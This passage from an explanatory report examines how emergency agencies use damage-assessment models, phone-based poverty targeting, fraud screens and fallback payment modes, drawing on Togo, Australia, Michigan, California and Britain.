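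The contest winner improved its model without new labels. Processing the ordinary and radar images separately before combining them raised its score on the new disasters from 0.054 to 0.110. The team then raised the score to 0.182 by having the software identify the type of disaster, adjusting the thresholds to suit, retraining on the model's most confident predictions for the new images, and combining several models. Retraining on a model's own predictions can reinforce its mistakes, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how often that happened.

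Guo and colleagues reduced the reliance on neighbouring buildings with an add-on that gives more weight to the building being assessed. With the add-on, damage elsewhere on a street caused 40% to 69% fewer false alarms about intact buildings. Training a model on artificial pictures of a single damaged house taught it to detect 88% of such pictures but did not improve its accuracy on real buildings that differed from their neighbours.

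A developer can at least discover the problem early by holding back a whole disaster for testing. The contest's second-placed team did this and saw its score fall from 0.267 to 0.148 before the final test. *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) also recommends this, after finding that simple facts such as the number of buildings in an image could help predict damage.

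### Checks in the field

After Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, emergency managers in Florida used a model to assess building damage from drone images. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) reports that the model assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. In earlier tests on four disasters it had not been trained on, it scored 0.554 out of 1, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. The team checked every result against the images before delivering it, but did not check the results on the ground.

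At Dekle Beach, the drone crew reduced the resolution of its images to send them over a weak connection. When the researchers later ran the model on the full-resolution images, 82.6% of the damage labels changed. Correcting the alignment between the images and the building outlines changed 39.1% of labels. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use*, say they had judged the low-resolution results invalid and withheld them. Images also took about a day to reach the team, so a faster model would have saved little time.

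Ground checks of automated damage assessments are rare. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) found only two, and neither followed a hurricane. One came after the 2023 tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, where Microsoft's researchers had trained a model on images of the town itself. The model detected 80% of the damaged buildings, and 86% of the buildings it marked as damaged were in fact damaged.

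A later check of health facilities after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey gave less encouraging results. Microsoft's map correctly identified 94% of undamaged facilities but only 43% of damaged ones. Robinson and colleagues attribute this partly to the software not counting rubble that fell outside the building outlines.

After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in 2025, HASTE found 96% of the buildings in the Black River area that people looking at the same kind of image judged to be damaged. Cloud hid 65,000 of the area's 110,000 buildings, which HASTE marks as unknown. A claims system that recorded them as undamaged would be wrong about many of them.

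People make mistakes with images too. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues compared damage labels for 15,814 buildings that both drones and satellites had photographed after three hurricanes. The labels differed for at least 29% of the buildings, and the satellite labels generally showed less damage, although the two sources gave similar counts of destroyed buildings. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, people misread drone images of Lake Charles, Louisiana, and some repairable houses were demolished as a result. The agencies involved then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters.

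### Choosing recipients from phone records in Togo

Lockdowns don't damage buildings, so agencies need other evidence to identify the people harmed. In April 2020 Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi. The government had no register of household incomes, but its voter register listed people's occupations and home areas. Informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, could apply by mobile phone. About 510,000 people received payments, at $22.50 a month for women and $20 for men.

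The government and GiveDirectly then extended the programme to the rural poor. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how recipients were chosen. The researchers used wealth estimates from satellite images to identify the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. In September 2020, interviewers phoned thousands of people in or near those areas and asked about their households and possessions. The researchers used a formula to turn the answers of 8,915 people into poverty estimates, then trained a model to predict poverty from patterns of phone use. They applied the model to the other subscribers, and there was enough money for the poorest 29%.

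*Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) reports that people registered 485,977 SIM cards between November 2020 and August 2021. Eligible applicants received five monthly payments.

The table shows each method's exclusion error, which is the share of the poorest 29% that it would have missed. The figures in the nationwide column come from a simulation.

| Method | Rural programme | Nationwide |
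|---|---:|---:|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal occupations, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Formula based on a full household survey | No data | 37% |

The phone model did best in the rural programme but still missed more than half of the people it was meant to find. Each method selected as many people as there were poor people, so for every poor person it missed, it selected someone less poor. Nationwide, paying people in the poorest occupations would have worked slightly better than the phone model, and a full survey much better, but Togo had no such survey of every household.

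The rural figures are also less certain than they look because the researchers trained and judged the model using the same poverty formula, which explains only about 48% of the variation in what households consume. The comparison also covers only phone users. Among them, the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but in rural areas only 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men.

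Registration also excluded people. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, after an average of four attempts. If these steps and the model's errors were independent, only about 14 in every 100 of the poorest voters in the eligible cantons would have received money (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47). A perfect model would have raised this to 29. Better publicity and an easier form could have helped about as much as a better model.

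### How quickly poverty models go out of date

The phone model's precision fell by 10% to 14% when the model or its data was about 18 months old. Aiken and colleagues note that this loss is nearly as large as the model's advantage over choosing recipients by area. An agency that built such a model in a calm year would therefore need a new survey soon after a crisis began.

Simpler formulas also become outdated. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes research in Burkina Faso by Hillebrecht and colleagues, who compared a poverty formula with rankings by local communities. The formula was better at first, but the community rankings overtook it after one year. In *Moving targets* (2023), Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock studied when such formulas need updating.

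Frequent updates don't help poverty models detect sudden losses of income. As the World Bank's Data Blog explains, these models usually rely on housing, possessions, education and household size, which barely change when income collapses. More sophisticated algorithms don't help either, because the inputs don't reflect the loss. Phone use may change faster, and Aiken and colleagues suggest training a model to find people whose consumption has fallen most. Novissi's rural programme targeted the poorest people, who were not necessarily those the pandemic had hurt most.

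### Australia's 2022 floods

Floods in New South Wales and Queensland in February and March 2022 led to more than 240,000 insurance claims. *Flood failure to future fairness*, the House of Representatives Standing Committee on Economics' report on its year-long inquiry, made 86 recommendations and found that insurers had collectively failed to meet their obligations. The Insurance Council of Australia's *House of Representatives Standing Committee on Economics' Inquiry Into Insurers' Responses* (2024) includes an apology to customers.

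The complaints were mostly about delay, poor communication and inconsistent decisions. A joint submission published by the Financial Rights Legal Centre also criticised confusing policy terms and widespread underinsurance. The consumer group CHOICE says insurers refused many claims on "flimsy grounds". The committee's chair, Daniel Mulino, told Country News that neighbours had received different outcomes after the same flood. An insurer without any automation could have failed in all these ways, so the complaints are not evidence that damage models were at fault.

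An insurer can use its own records to separate the possible causes:

| Complaint | Evidence to look for | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has visited | A long wait for a first visit on most claims | Too few assessors |
| No news since the visit | A finished report, but no call or letter | Poor communication |
| Refusal of a claim for a flooded house | A low damage score and no visit | Automation |
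| A neighbour got a different answer | The same water level and policy terms | Inconsistent rules or training |

A damage model mainly helps with the shortage of assessors. If an insurer has 10,000 claims and its assessors can visit 500 houses a week, the last claimant will wait 20 weeks. If the insurer can pay 4,000 obvious claims from images, the wait falls to 12 weeks. Images cannot settle every dispute, because a policy may cover rain that came through the roof but exclude water from a rising river, and a picture of a wet street does not show which one caused the damage inside a house.

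The committee also proposed requiring insurers to accept in full any claim they had not decided within 12 months. This would put the burden of a backlog on the insurer rather than on claimants, as California's ten-day deadline for identity documents had done. An insurer short of assessors might rush to refuse claims in the eleventh month, so a regulator would need to monitor refusals as well as delays. Another recommendation would require insurers to report their unresolved claims after each declared disaster.

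### A rule for using the score

The accuracy a damage score needs depends on how the score can affect a claim. Suppose 1,000 people file claims and 200 of their houses are damaged. Suppose also that the model performs as well as Microsoft's map did on Turkish health facilities, where it correctly identified 43% of damaged buildings and 94% of undamaged ones.

| Houses | Score | If the score can only speed payment | If the score can refuse |
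|---|---|---|---|
| 86 damaged | High | Early payment | Payment |
| 114 damaged | Low | Ordinary inspection | Wrongful refusal |
| 48 undamaged | High | Mistaken early payment | Mistaken payment |
| 752 undamaged | Low | Ordinary inspection | Correct refusal |

The model classifies 84% of the houses correctly. If a high score triggers an advance of $1,000, the 48 mistaken payments cost $48,000, or about $558 for each of the 86 households that get help early. That may be worth paying if those households would otherwise borrow or sleep in a damp house. The 114 households that the model misses are no worse off, provided they keep their place in the queue. If inspectors always visit high-scoring houses first, the missed households may wait much longer, so the agency should set a maximum wait for everyone.

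An agency that refused claims because of low scores from the same model would turn away 57% of the people with real damage, so it should not use the model this way. For floods, an agency should not refuse a claim on an image-based score alone, because the image does not show whether water got inside. For wind damage, a low score on a clear, recent image could justify asking for photographs or sending an inspector. The agency should never count cloud or a missing building outline against the claimant.

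An agency that still wants to refuse wind claims on a low score alone should first inspect a random sample of low-scoring houses from the same disaster. If inspectors visit 300 and find no damage, the true damage rate among low-scoring houses is probably below 1%. If they find damage in 15, about 5% of refusals would be wrong, and each of those claimants would have to appeal to get money the agency owed them.

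The same distinction applies to poverty scores. When Togo had money to pay only 29% of people, a model that missed 53% of the poorest was better than a lottery that would have missed 70%. If the law entitled every poor household to a payment, the same score could help an agency find people to invite, but it would not justify turning anyone away.

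## Changing the checks during an emergency

Any check that can stop a payment, such as an identity match or a damage score, may become a bottleneck in a surge, putting managers under pressure to relax it. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency relaxed most of its checks within about five weeks in the spring of 2020 and spent much of the rest of the year restoring them. In its review for the Michigan Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity, Deloitte dated each step from emails, change records and interviews.

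### What the agency switched off

On 18 March 2020 the agency began removing the ten-day hold that gave employers time to dispute a claim. The change took full effect on 31 March. Deloitte found no federal or state instruction that required it.

The agency also broke up its Investigations unit. From 30 March the unit's 76 employees joined other teams, and many answered telephones. At the peak the agency had about 1,800 contractors for this kind of work, so the investigators would have added only about 4%, but they mattered more in late March, before the first contractors arrived. The staff who normally audited samples of claims also moved to processing.

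Some managers objected. On 3 April the head of internal controls, Teresa Burns, emailed colleagues that the agency's director, Steve Gray, had reportedly told staff that fraud prevention was not a high priority. Gray later denied saying this. The managers decided not to take their concerns to the department above them. Three days later the state's technology department wrote a document setting out the risks of making so many changes so quickly, but the agency's leaders never signed it.

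On 7 April an email chain titled "Another case to track down" turned into a request to shut off identity verification "in whatever capacity we can for the time being". By 13 April the agency had switched off every filter in Fraud Manager, its screening program, except the one for suspicious bank routing numbers, which staff considered the most useful. By 24 April it had also stopped matching claims against driver's licence records, because doing so flagged too many honest people.

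| Check | Relaxed | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations unit | 30 March | Partly on 22 May |
| Ten-day hold | 31 March | 24 September |
| Fraud screen before payment | 31 March, by accident | 19 May |
| Documents to prove identity | 11 April | 28 July |
| Fraud Manager filters | 13 April | 22 May to 29 June |
| Driver's licence match | 24 April | Still off in late October |

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in its reply to a state audit, *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), that its Investigations unit did not return to full strength until January 2021.

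Most of these changes had a sensible reason. Dropping the licence match, for example, probably did little harm, because exact matching catches few thieves. Much of the damage came from the changes in combination.

### How payments overtook the fraud screen

Before the pandemic, Fraud Manager's evening screening was early enough, because claimants could not certify their first weeks of unemployment until about two weeks after filing. The ten-day hold therefore also ensured that the screening ran before any payment.

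Two changes removed this delay. Without the hold, a claimant could certify on the day she filed. With more generous backdating, which the agency extended from 5 April, she also had several past weeks to certify. The order of events changed as follows:

| Step | Before 31 March | 31 March to 19 May | After 19 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claimant files | Claimant files | Claimant files |
| 2 | Fraud screen runs that evening | Claimant certifies past weeks | Fraud screen runs at once |
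| 3 | System holds flagged claims | System releases payment | System holds flagged claims |
| 4 | Claimant certifies two weeks later | Fraud screen runs that evening | Claimant certifies past weeks |
| 5 | System pays if there is no hold | System holds flagged claims | System pays if there is no hold |

Suppose a thief filed a PUA claim on the morning of 20 April and backdated it to 2 February. He could certify for 11 weeks at up to $362 a week, plus the $600 federal supplement for three of those weeks, and the system could release up to $5,782 that day. If Fraud Manager flagged the claim that evening, the hold would stop only later payments.

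Nobody had changed when Fraud Manager ran, so a test of that program alone would have found nothing wrong. Staff noticed the problem on 18 May, when they examined a group of PUA claims that the system had paid and then flagged. Six of the claims used the same bank account. The next day the agency stopped all benefit payments and moved the screening ahead of payment. On 27 May it estimated that it might have paid $1.5 billion on higher-risk claims before screening them.

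The fault lasted seven weeks, and the other changes probably made it harder to notice. With most filters off from 13 April, Fraud Manager had fewer criteria for flagging paid claims, and the people who would have investigated the flags were answering telephones.

The agency later told the state auditor that, without the sequencing error, Fraud Manager or other tools would have flagged the fraudulent claims in the auditor's sample before payment. This is doubtful for any filed between mid-April and late May, because even without the error, Fraud Manager would have applied only the bank routing filter to them. The agency therefore overstated the role of the error relative to its own decision to remove the other filters.

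### A release that freed the wrong claims

When the agency dropped the licence match, it also had the software automatically clear the identity issues the match had already raised, so that those people could be paid. Because of a coding error, the software also paid claims that the agency was holding for a Social Security mismatch or one of the remaining fraud criteria.

Deloitte does not describe the faulty code. One error that would produce this result is to release the whole claim when the program should remove only one of its holds:

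| Reasons for the hold | Correct action | Action with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Licence mismatch | Pay | Pay |
| Licence mismatch and Social Security mismatch | Keep holding | Pay |
| Licence mismatch and suspicious bank | Keep holding | Pay |

An agency can catch an error like this by counting the claims in a trial run before paying them. If 50,000 claims have a licence mismatch and 35,000 of those have no other hold, the program should release 35,000. With the error, the trial run would list all 50,000, and the agency could correct the code. Deloitte gives no figure for how many claims Michigan released by mistake.

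### From $1,448 to $19,450

Both faults became more expensive as the largest possible first payment grew. Before the pandemic it was $1,448, or four weeks at $362. By 25 July 2020 a new PUA claimant could ask for 25 past weeks, 17 of them with the supplement. Deloitte gives the new maximum as $19,450, but its own components add up to slightly less:

(25 × $362) + (17 × $600) = $9,050 + $10,200 = $19,250

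Most of the increase came from backdating. If the state had kept the four-week limit, the supplement alone would have raised the maximum to 4 × $962, or $3,848.

Federal rules required backdating for PUA. For ordinary claims, the governor had allowed 28 days of backdating, and the agency chose to extend this to 1 March because its telephone lines and network were overwhelmed and people could not file on time. That was a fair reason to accept late claims, but the agency did not have to pay all the missed weeks at once.

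On 11 June the agency began requiring a manager to review any payment for more than four weeks. On 20 June it changed the test to payments of $11,000 or more, so a payment for 11 weeks at the full rate with the supplement ($10,582) no longer needed review. On 7 July it returned to the four-week test, but only for first payments. According to McClallen, a reporter for The Center Square, the state auditor later found that changes to the review criteria had let large, risky payments go out unreviewed, and that some managers had too little training to review payments well.

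### Stopping 640,000 claims and releasing them again

In May the agency stopped payment on 640,000 claims because it had trouble verifying who had filed them. It had already paid 340,000 of these claimants at least once. At their usual pace, staff would have needed at least a year to resolve the identity issues by hand.

The agency therefore made the identity check easier. Staff had been allowed to clear claimants by telephone since April. Under a version of the rules issued on 5 June, a caller had to give four of five details correctly: date of birth, driver's licence number, current address, telephone number on file, and most recent employer. Callers without a licence could give a different detail, such as how many dependants they had. An identity thief who had filed the claim would know most of these details from filling in the form.

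From 14 June the software cleared some identity issues as soon as the claimant uploaded a document, apparently before anyone had read it. On 29 June it also bulk-cleared the types of identity issue where the agency estimated that 7% to 8% of claims were fraudulent.

Investigators later found fraud among the claims released in bulk, which was inevitable at those rates. A better test of the release is whether it did less harm than a long wait. If 7.5% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent and each fraudulent claim costs the agency $9,000, the agency loses $67.5 million, or about $730 for each of the 92,500 honest claimants. Many people would lose far more than that by waiting months for their benefits. Even at a fraud rate of 30%, the loss would be about $3,860 per honest claimant.

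The June release was therefore probably right in principle, although it relied on the agency's own estimates of fraud, which Deloitte did not test. The agency handled other parts of the reversal badly. The head of benefits learned on a 29 June call that staff could no longer verify identity by telephone, and asked for a written notice. The agency did not issue one until 28 July, so for a month some staff may have followed the old rule and others the new one.

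### Staff who overrode holds

The agency hired its contractors quickly through three outside firms, and perhaps 30% of the contractors left during the pandemic. The agency didn't run background checks because it expected the firms to run them. One firm's statement of work included the assumption that no checks were required.

In July 2020 federal prosecutors charged one of that firm's contractors with releasing hundreds of fraudulent claims, worth more than $2 million, in a scheme that began in April. The agency had dismissed her on 17 June but discovered on 30 June that she was still accessing its systems. In August prosecutors charged a lead claims examiner with overriding fraud holds to release more than $1.1 million. The state blocked another $761,000 that he had allegedly tried to release. He was an agency employee, so stricter rules for contractors would not have stopped him.

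In 2022, the state auditor found that the agency had failed to run proper background checks on more than 5,500 new employees (WNMU-FM, *State audit*, 2022). The agency had also been slow to remove temporary workers' access, and it did not monitor database use more closely after prosecutors charged one worker with a $3.8 million fraud (Michigan Chamber, *Advocacy News*, 2022).

An agency that hires quickly can require a second person to approve any override of a fraud hold. If it lacks the staff for that, it can require a second approval only for large payments and check each day how many holds each employee has released.

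### What the losses came to

In November 2020, Michigan expected to lose "hundreds of millions" of dollars to impostors. A year later, Deloitte estimated those losses at $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion, according to Michigan Chamber's *Advocacy News* (2021). Deloitte estimated that another $5.6 billion to $5.7 billion had gone to people who probably made false statements or used false documents. About 2.9% of the combined amount came from the fund that Michigan employers pay into.

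The impostor losses alone equal about 12% of the $22.9 billion the agency paid between mid-March and late October 2020. Federal auditors had estimated that fraud of all kinds made up 3.9% of Michigan's pandemic benefits over a similar period. The auditors used a small sample, and Deloitte counted claims that were likely to be fraudulent, so the true rate is uncertain.

It is also unclear how much of the fraud came early. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency says that more than 99.54% of impostor fraud took place in the first 90 days of the pandemic, and that impostors received 0.46% of benefits paid between October 2020 and September 2021. The two percentages add up to exactly 100, which suggests that somebody subtracted the second from 100 to get the first. That would be a mistake, because 0.46% is a share of benefits, not of fraud. Most of the fraud probably did come early, but the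 99.54% figure is poor evidence for it.

The state auditor published several larger totals that include much more than fraud. In 2021 the auditor estimated that the agency had overpaid $3.9 billion, according to WKAR's *Auditor General’s report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021). In January 2023 the auditor counted $10.2 billion paid to people who were ineligible or potentially ineligible, according to Bridge Michigan. Faulty application and certification forms accounted for most of the $10.2 billion, and many of the people who used them may have qualified. Adding the totals together could count some payments twice.

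A final audit in December 2023 found $245 million in payments on claims from ineligible people, including prisoners, the dead, and people outside the usual working ages. The agency said most of the possible improper payments came early in the pandemic, but the auditor's office disputed this, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023).

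The same audit found about 800,000 fraud investigations still open in December 2022. The agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud*. (The article also says the agency had closed 72.7% of 2.1 million investigations, which would leave only about 573,000 open.) Some of the unpaid claimants must have been thieves whom the agency had stopped, but others may have been honest people who had waited more than two years or given up. The agency could estimate how many were honest by investigating a random sample.

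By contrast, the agency had found intentional misrepresentation in only 28 PUA claims, worth $342,000, according to McClallen. This was partly because nobody had programmed its main system, MiDAS, to detect PUA eligibility fraud or add the penalties. Before 2015, the same system had imposed fraud penalties on thousands of people without adequate evidence.

### The agency's defence and Deloitte's part

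The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency argued in *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023) that the auditors ignored the conditions of 2020. It said that leaders of both parties were calling for quick payments and that weekly claims peaked at 77 times their usual level.

Good evidence supports this defence. Twenty state representatives asked the governor in June 2020 to replace the agency's leaders because payments were taking too long. One of them, Steve Johnson, later chaired the House Oversight Committee and criticised the agency for sending out money without verifying eligibility. WKAR also reports that in April 2020 the agency's leaders had explained to the governor's office the choice between speed and the risk of overpayment.

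This pressure helps explain why the agency removed the hold and the filters. It is a weaker excuse for the two software faults, because testing the changes would have delayed payments only briefly.

Deloitte's account of those faults has limits. Deloitte interviewed 24 people and reviewed documents from the state, but it did not test Fraud Manager or verify the state's data. Interviewees disagreed about why the agency had made some changes and who had approved them. Deloitte staff also began helping the agency's investigators in July 2020, during the review.

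The agency later chose Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract. They signed it in April 2023, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023). Deloitte sells claims software, so it could gain from a report that made the old software look bad. There is no evidence that this influenced its review, and five of the seven problems it identified were about staffing or policy rather than technology. Still, an independent test of the code would be better evidence of what went wrong.

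Michigan's new unemployment system, MiUI, went fully live on 9 November 2026. Briscoe (2026) reports in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* that MiUI automates routine tasks so that staff can spend more time on complex claims. The system has not yet been through a surge.

### A procedure for emergency changes

An emergency procedure has to be short enough that people under pressure will follow it. Michigan's procedure in 2020 already required staff to complete an approval form for each software change and policy notice. Deloitte could not find the form for nine of the 18 software changes it cited, or for three of the six notices. Executives had approved those three notices by email.

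In December 2021 the governor ordered the agency not to suspend Fraud Manager, or similar technology, without approval from the director of its parent department. The order would make it harder to switch off the filters quietly, but it would not have prevented the sequencing fault, because Fraud Manager was still running every evening.

The following seven requirements would have addressed the problems in Michigan:

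| Requirement | What the agency does | What went wrong in Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | One official approves or refuses each change in writing | Leaders left a warning about the risks unsigned |
| Expiry date | The change ends after 14 days unless the owner renews it | The licence match was still off after six months |
| Test of the order of operations | Staff follow a fictitious claim from filing to payment | The system paid claims before screening them |
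| Small trial | The change first applies to 1% of claims, chosen at random | A bulk release freed the wrong claims |
| Random audit | Investigators check some of the claims paid under the new rule | Investigators and auditors were doing other work |
| Limit on first payments | The system pays four weeks now and the rest after checks | More than $19,000 could leave in one payment |
| Way back | Staff save the old settings and list every affected claim | Some restored filters contained coding errors |

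To test the order of operations, staff could file a fictitious claim with a suspicious bank account, backdate it by eight weeks, certify it the same day and see whether the system tries to pay. They should then repeat the test on a claim with two holds and clear only one. It would be better still to have the payment program permanently block any claim that has an open hold or no completed fraud screen, so that changing the timetable can't cause a claim to be paid before its checks are finished.

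The small trial limits the harm from mistakes that the tests miss. Michigan could have released 6,400 of its 640,000 stopped claims first and investigated 300 of them. If 7.5% were fraudulent, the agency could have estimated the rate to within about three percentage points, and it would have noticed a much higher rate before releasing the rest.

These steps need not delay a change for long. The agency took 13 days to remove the ten-day hold, and it switched off the filters four days after requesting the change. The owner could approve a change in the morning, staff could test it that afternoon, and the trial could begin the next day. Investigators could report their first results while the technical staff prepared the full release.

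An expiry date forces the agency to reconsider the change before something goes wrong. With a two-week expiry, the filters that Michigan removed on 13 April would have come up for renewal on 27 April and again on 11 May. But staff first discussed restoring them on 11 May, after a woman reported that somebody had filed a claim in her name. The agency should not let a check return automatically at full strength, because the sudden return could stop thousands of claims overnight. Restoring a check is also a change, so it needs the same tests and trial.

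The agency should also work out in advance which honest claimants a change will affect. When Michigan moved to its new unemployment system, MiUI, it expected the downtime and a new weekly schedule to make some claimants appear to have certified late. It told them to answer any questionnaire they received and said it would accept the delay in most cases, according to Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026). It planned to review each case individually, which could take a lot of staff time in a surge. If the agency knows that its own downtime caused a delay, it could program the software to accept the late certification without sending a questionnaire.

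A limit on first payments protects money that the agency would struggle to recover. By late 2023 Michigan had recovered $90.6 million, about 3% of its estimated losses to impostors. At the highest benefit rates of July 2020, first payments on 1,000 fraudulent claims could have totaled $19.25 million. Limiting first payments to four weeks of benefits would have cut this to $3.85 million, and an honest claimant would still have received up to $3,848 immediately. The software should release the rest as soon as the automated checks are complete, because sending every large claim to a manager would create another queue.

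## Designing fallback modes

Michigan's managers improvised their emergency measures within weeks, while callers overwhelmed the phone lines. An agency can instead prepare a fallback mode, a simpler way of operating for when it cannot rely on its normal process, and test it in a quiet year. It should also decide in advance when to start and stop using it, because managers will have little time to decide during a surge.

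### Six modes and their costs

The table sets out the main choices. Each agency would need to adjust the time limits to its own laws and staffing.

| Mode | Trigger | Exit condition | Main cost | People it harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay provisionally and check later | Staff cannot settle eligibility questions within two weeks | Staff can settle new questions in two weeks again | Payments to ineligible people, plus a stock of postponed checks | Honest people who later have to repay |
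| Pay a capped first amount | Large first payments fall due before checks finish | Checks finish before payment again | The capped amount on each fraudulent claim | People with large debts or arrears |
| Hold only after notice | A filter flags many claims already in payment | Staff have decided the flagged claims | Benefits paid to fraudsters during the notice period | People who miss or misunderstand the notice |
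| Pause all payments briefly | Linked claims suddenly multiply, or a fraud screen fails | A fixed date, at most a week away | A delay for everyone | People without savings |
| Use simpler rules | Referrals exceed staff capacity | Referrals under the normal rules would fit within capacity | More payments of the wrong amount | People whose circumstances the simple rule ignores |
| Send only selected cases to staff | Referrals exceed staff capacity | Staff can review every referred case within a week | Mistakes in cases that staff never see | People with unusual claims that the selection misses |

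An agency can use different modes for different claims. Provisional payment suits doubts about eligibility, such as whether a claimant was available for work, because the agency knows whom it paid and can ask for the money back. It does not suit doubts about identity, because a thief will ignore a request for repayment. Washington State's Employment Security Department continues with "conditional payments" when a question arises about someone it is already paying, unless the question concerns identity (Washington State Auditor's Office, *Washington's Unemployment Benefit Programs in 2020*, 2021).

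California's Legislative Analyst's Office suggests a simpler rule, in which the state calculates first payments from the wages employers have already reported and lets claimants correct the figures later. This would avoid many mismatches in work history but would not help self-employed people.

The office also thought California should have given people 30 days to prove their identity before stopping 1.1 million claims in December 2020. At the state's average benefit of about $330 a week, paying as many as 500,000 fraudsters for those 30 days would have cost about $700 million, or roughly $1,200 for each of the 600,000 honest claimants who would have kept their income. Federal supplements would have raised the cost. Notice is therefore easier to justify when a hold is likely to last many weeks.

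### Three modes compared

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims and is considering three modes. It could pay everyone in full at once and check later. It could pay a capped amount at once and the rest after a week of matching claims against other records. Or it could pause all payments for that week. The comparison uses these invented figures:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---:|
| Share of claims that are fraudulent | 10% |
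| First payment due on each claim | $9,000 |
| Capped first payment | $2,000 |
| Share of fraud that the week of matching finds | 40% |
| Share of stolen money the agency recovers | 5% |
| Cost to an honest claimant of a week with no payment | $200 |
| Cost to an honest claimant of a week's wait after a capped payment | $20 |

If the agency pays in full, the 10,000 fraudsters take $90 million, or $85.5 million after recoveries. With a cap, the 4,000 fraudsters found by matching keep only their first $2,000, and the other 6,000 receive the full amount. With a pause, those 4,000 receive nothing, but 90,000 honest people wait a week for any money.

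| Mode | Fraud losses after recovery | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pay in full | $85.5 million | $0 | $85.5 million |
| Capped payment | $58.9 million | $1.8 million | $60.7 million |
| One-week pause | $51.3 million | $18.0 million | $69.3 million |

The capped payment costs least here. The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the new totals in millions of dollars.

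| Changed assumption | Pay in full | Capped payment | One-week pause |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% of claims are fraudulent | 25.7 | 19.6 | 34.8 |
| 30% of claims are fraudulent | 256.5 | 178.1 | 167.9 |
| Matching finds only 10% of fraud | 85.5 | 80.7 | 95.0 |
| The agency recovers 57% of stolen money | 38.7 | 28.5 | 41.2 |
| Waiting costs $200 even after a capped payment | 85.5 | 76.9 | 69.3 |
| Matching wrongly flags 5% of honest people, who wait ten weeks | 85.5 | 74.2 | 96.3 |

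The last row assumes that a ten-week hold costs an honest claimant $6,000, or $3,000 if she has already received the capped amount.

The pause becomes the cheapest mode if more than about 19% of claims are fraudulent, or if the capped payment is too small to cover people's urgent bills. It becomes the most expensive if the matching finds less than about 21% of the fraud, or if the agency can recover more than half of what it loses. Paying in full costs less than the capped payment only if less than about 0.8% of claims are fraudulent or the matching finds almost none of the fraud. The comparison understates the cost of paying in full because it leaves out the cost of checking everyone later.

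### California pays people awaiting a decision

By 17 July 2021, 226,090 Californians had waited more than 21 days for the Employment Development Department (EDD) to act on their claims, according to KHSU's *Still waiting for unemployment* (2021). EDD had been stopping payments to people already on benefits whenever a new question arose about their eligibility, and many then waited weeks for an interview. In July it began paying these claimants while it investigated. EDD reports in its *2021 Year in Review* (2021) that the change helped more than 455,000 claimants that year.

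The *Notice of Class Action Settlement* from California's Employment Development Department (EDD) gives the terms, which followed a lawsuit by the Center for Workers' Rights. If the question concerns only past weeks, EDD keeps paying. If it concerns current or future weeks, EDD has until the end of the week after it learned of the question to decide. If it misses that deadline, it makes a conditional payment, except to people who are fully employed or earning too much, are already disqualified, are serving a penalty for a false statement, or owe EDD for an earlier overpayment.

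EDD must tell each claimant what the question is, how to answer it, and that she may have to repay the money. If it later decides against her, it must send her a form to request a waiver. The arrangement covers only people who have already received at least one payment, so it does not help new applicants whose first payment is delayed.

EDD's earlier attempt to pay claims before checking them had fewer limits. On 20 March 2020, California's labor secretary told EDD to pay claims without deciding whether people were able and available to work. The California State Auditor found that EDD also stopped checking other questions, such as whether people had left their jobs without good cause, and that the secretary's agency did not learn of this for several months. In December, the US Department of Labor ordered EDD to resume all these decisions and work through the ones it had postponed.

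In April 2020 the secretary also suspended claimants' fortnightly certifications to reduce traffic on EDD's website. The suspension covered eight weeks from mid-March, and EDD paid nearly 1.7 million people more than $5.5 billion without certifications. Within days, EDD's director reported that traffic had not fallen. Many claimants certified anyway, and those who did so by post created extra work for staff. EDD later asked everyone to certify for the missing weeks, and about a third had not done so by the November deadline. A short trial might have shown that the suspension would add work without helping the website.

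### Britain checks its claims a year later

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people with low incomes. Entitlement depends on earnings, savings, rent and who lives in the household, so each claim needs many checks. When claims surged in March 2020, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) relaxed about 200 controls and moved 6,000 of its 8,000 counter-fraud and compliance staff to processing claims, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2022). It checked identity by telephone instead of in person and took people's word for their rent. These changes allowed DWP to pay an extra 2.4 million claims in the early months, according to a ministerial answer published on Parallel Parliament (*Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*).

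DWP estimated that the relaxed controls had led it to overpay £1.3 billion by March 2021. Spread over 2.4 million claims, that is about £540 each. Many families would have lost more than that by waiting months for their money, but probably not by waiting a week.

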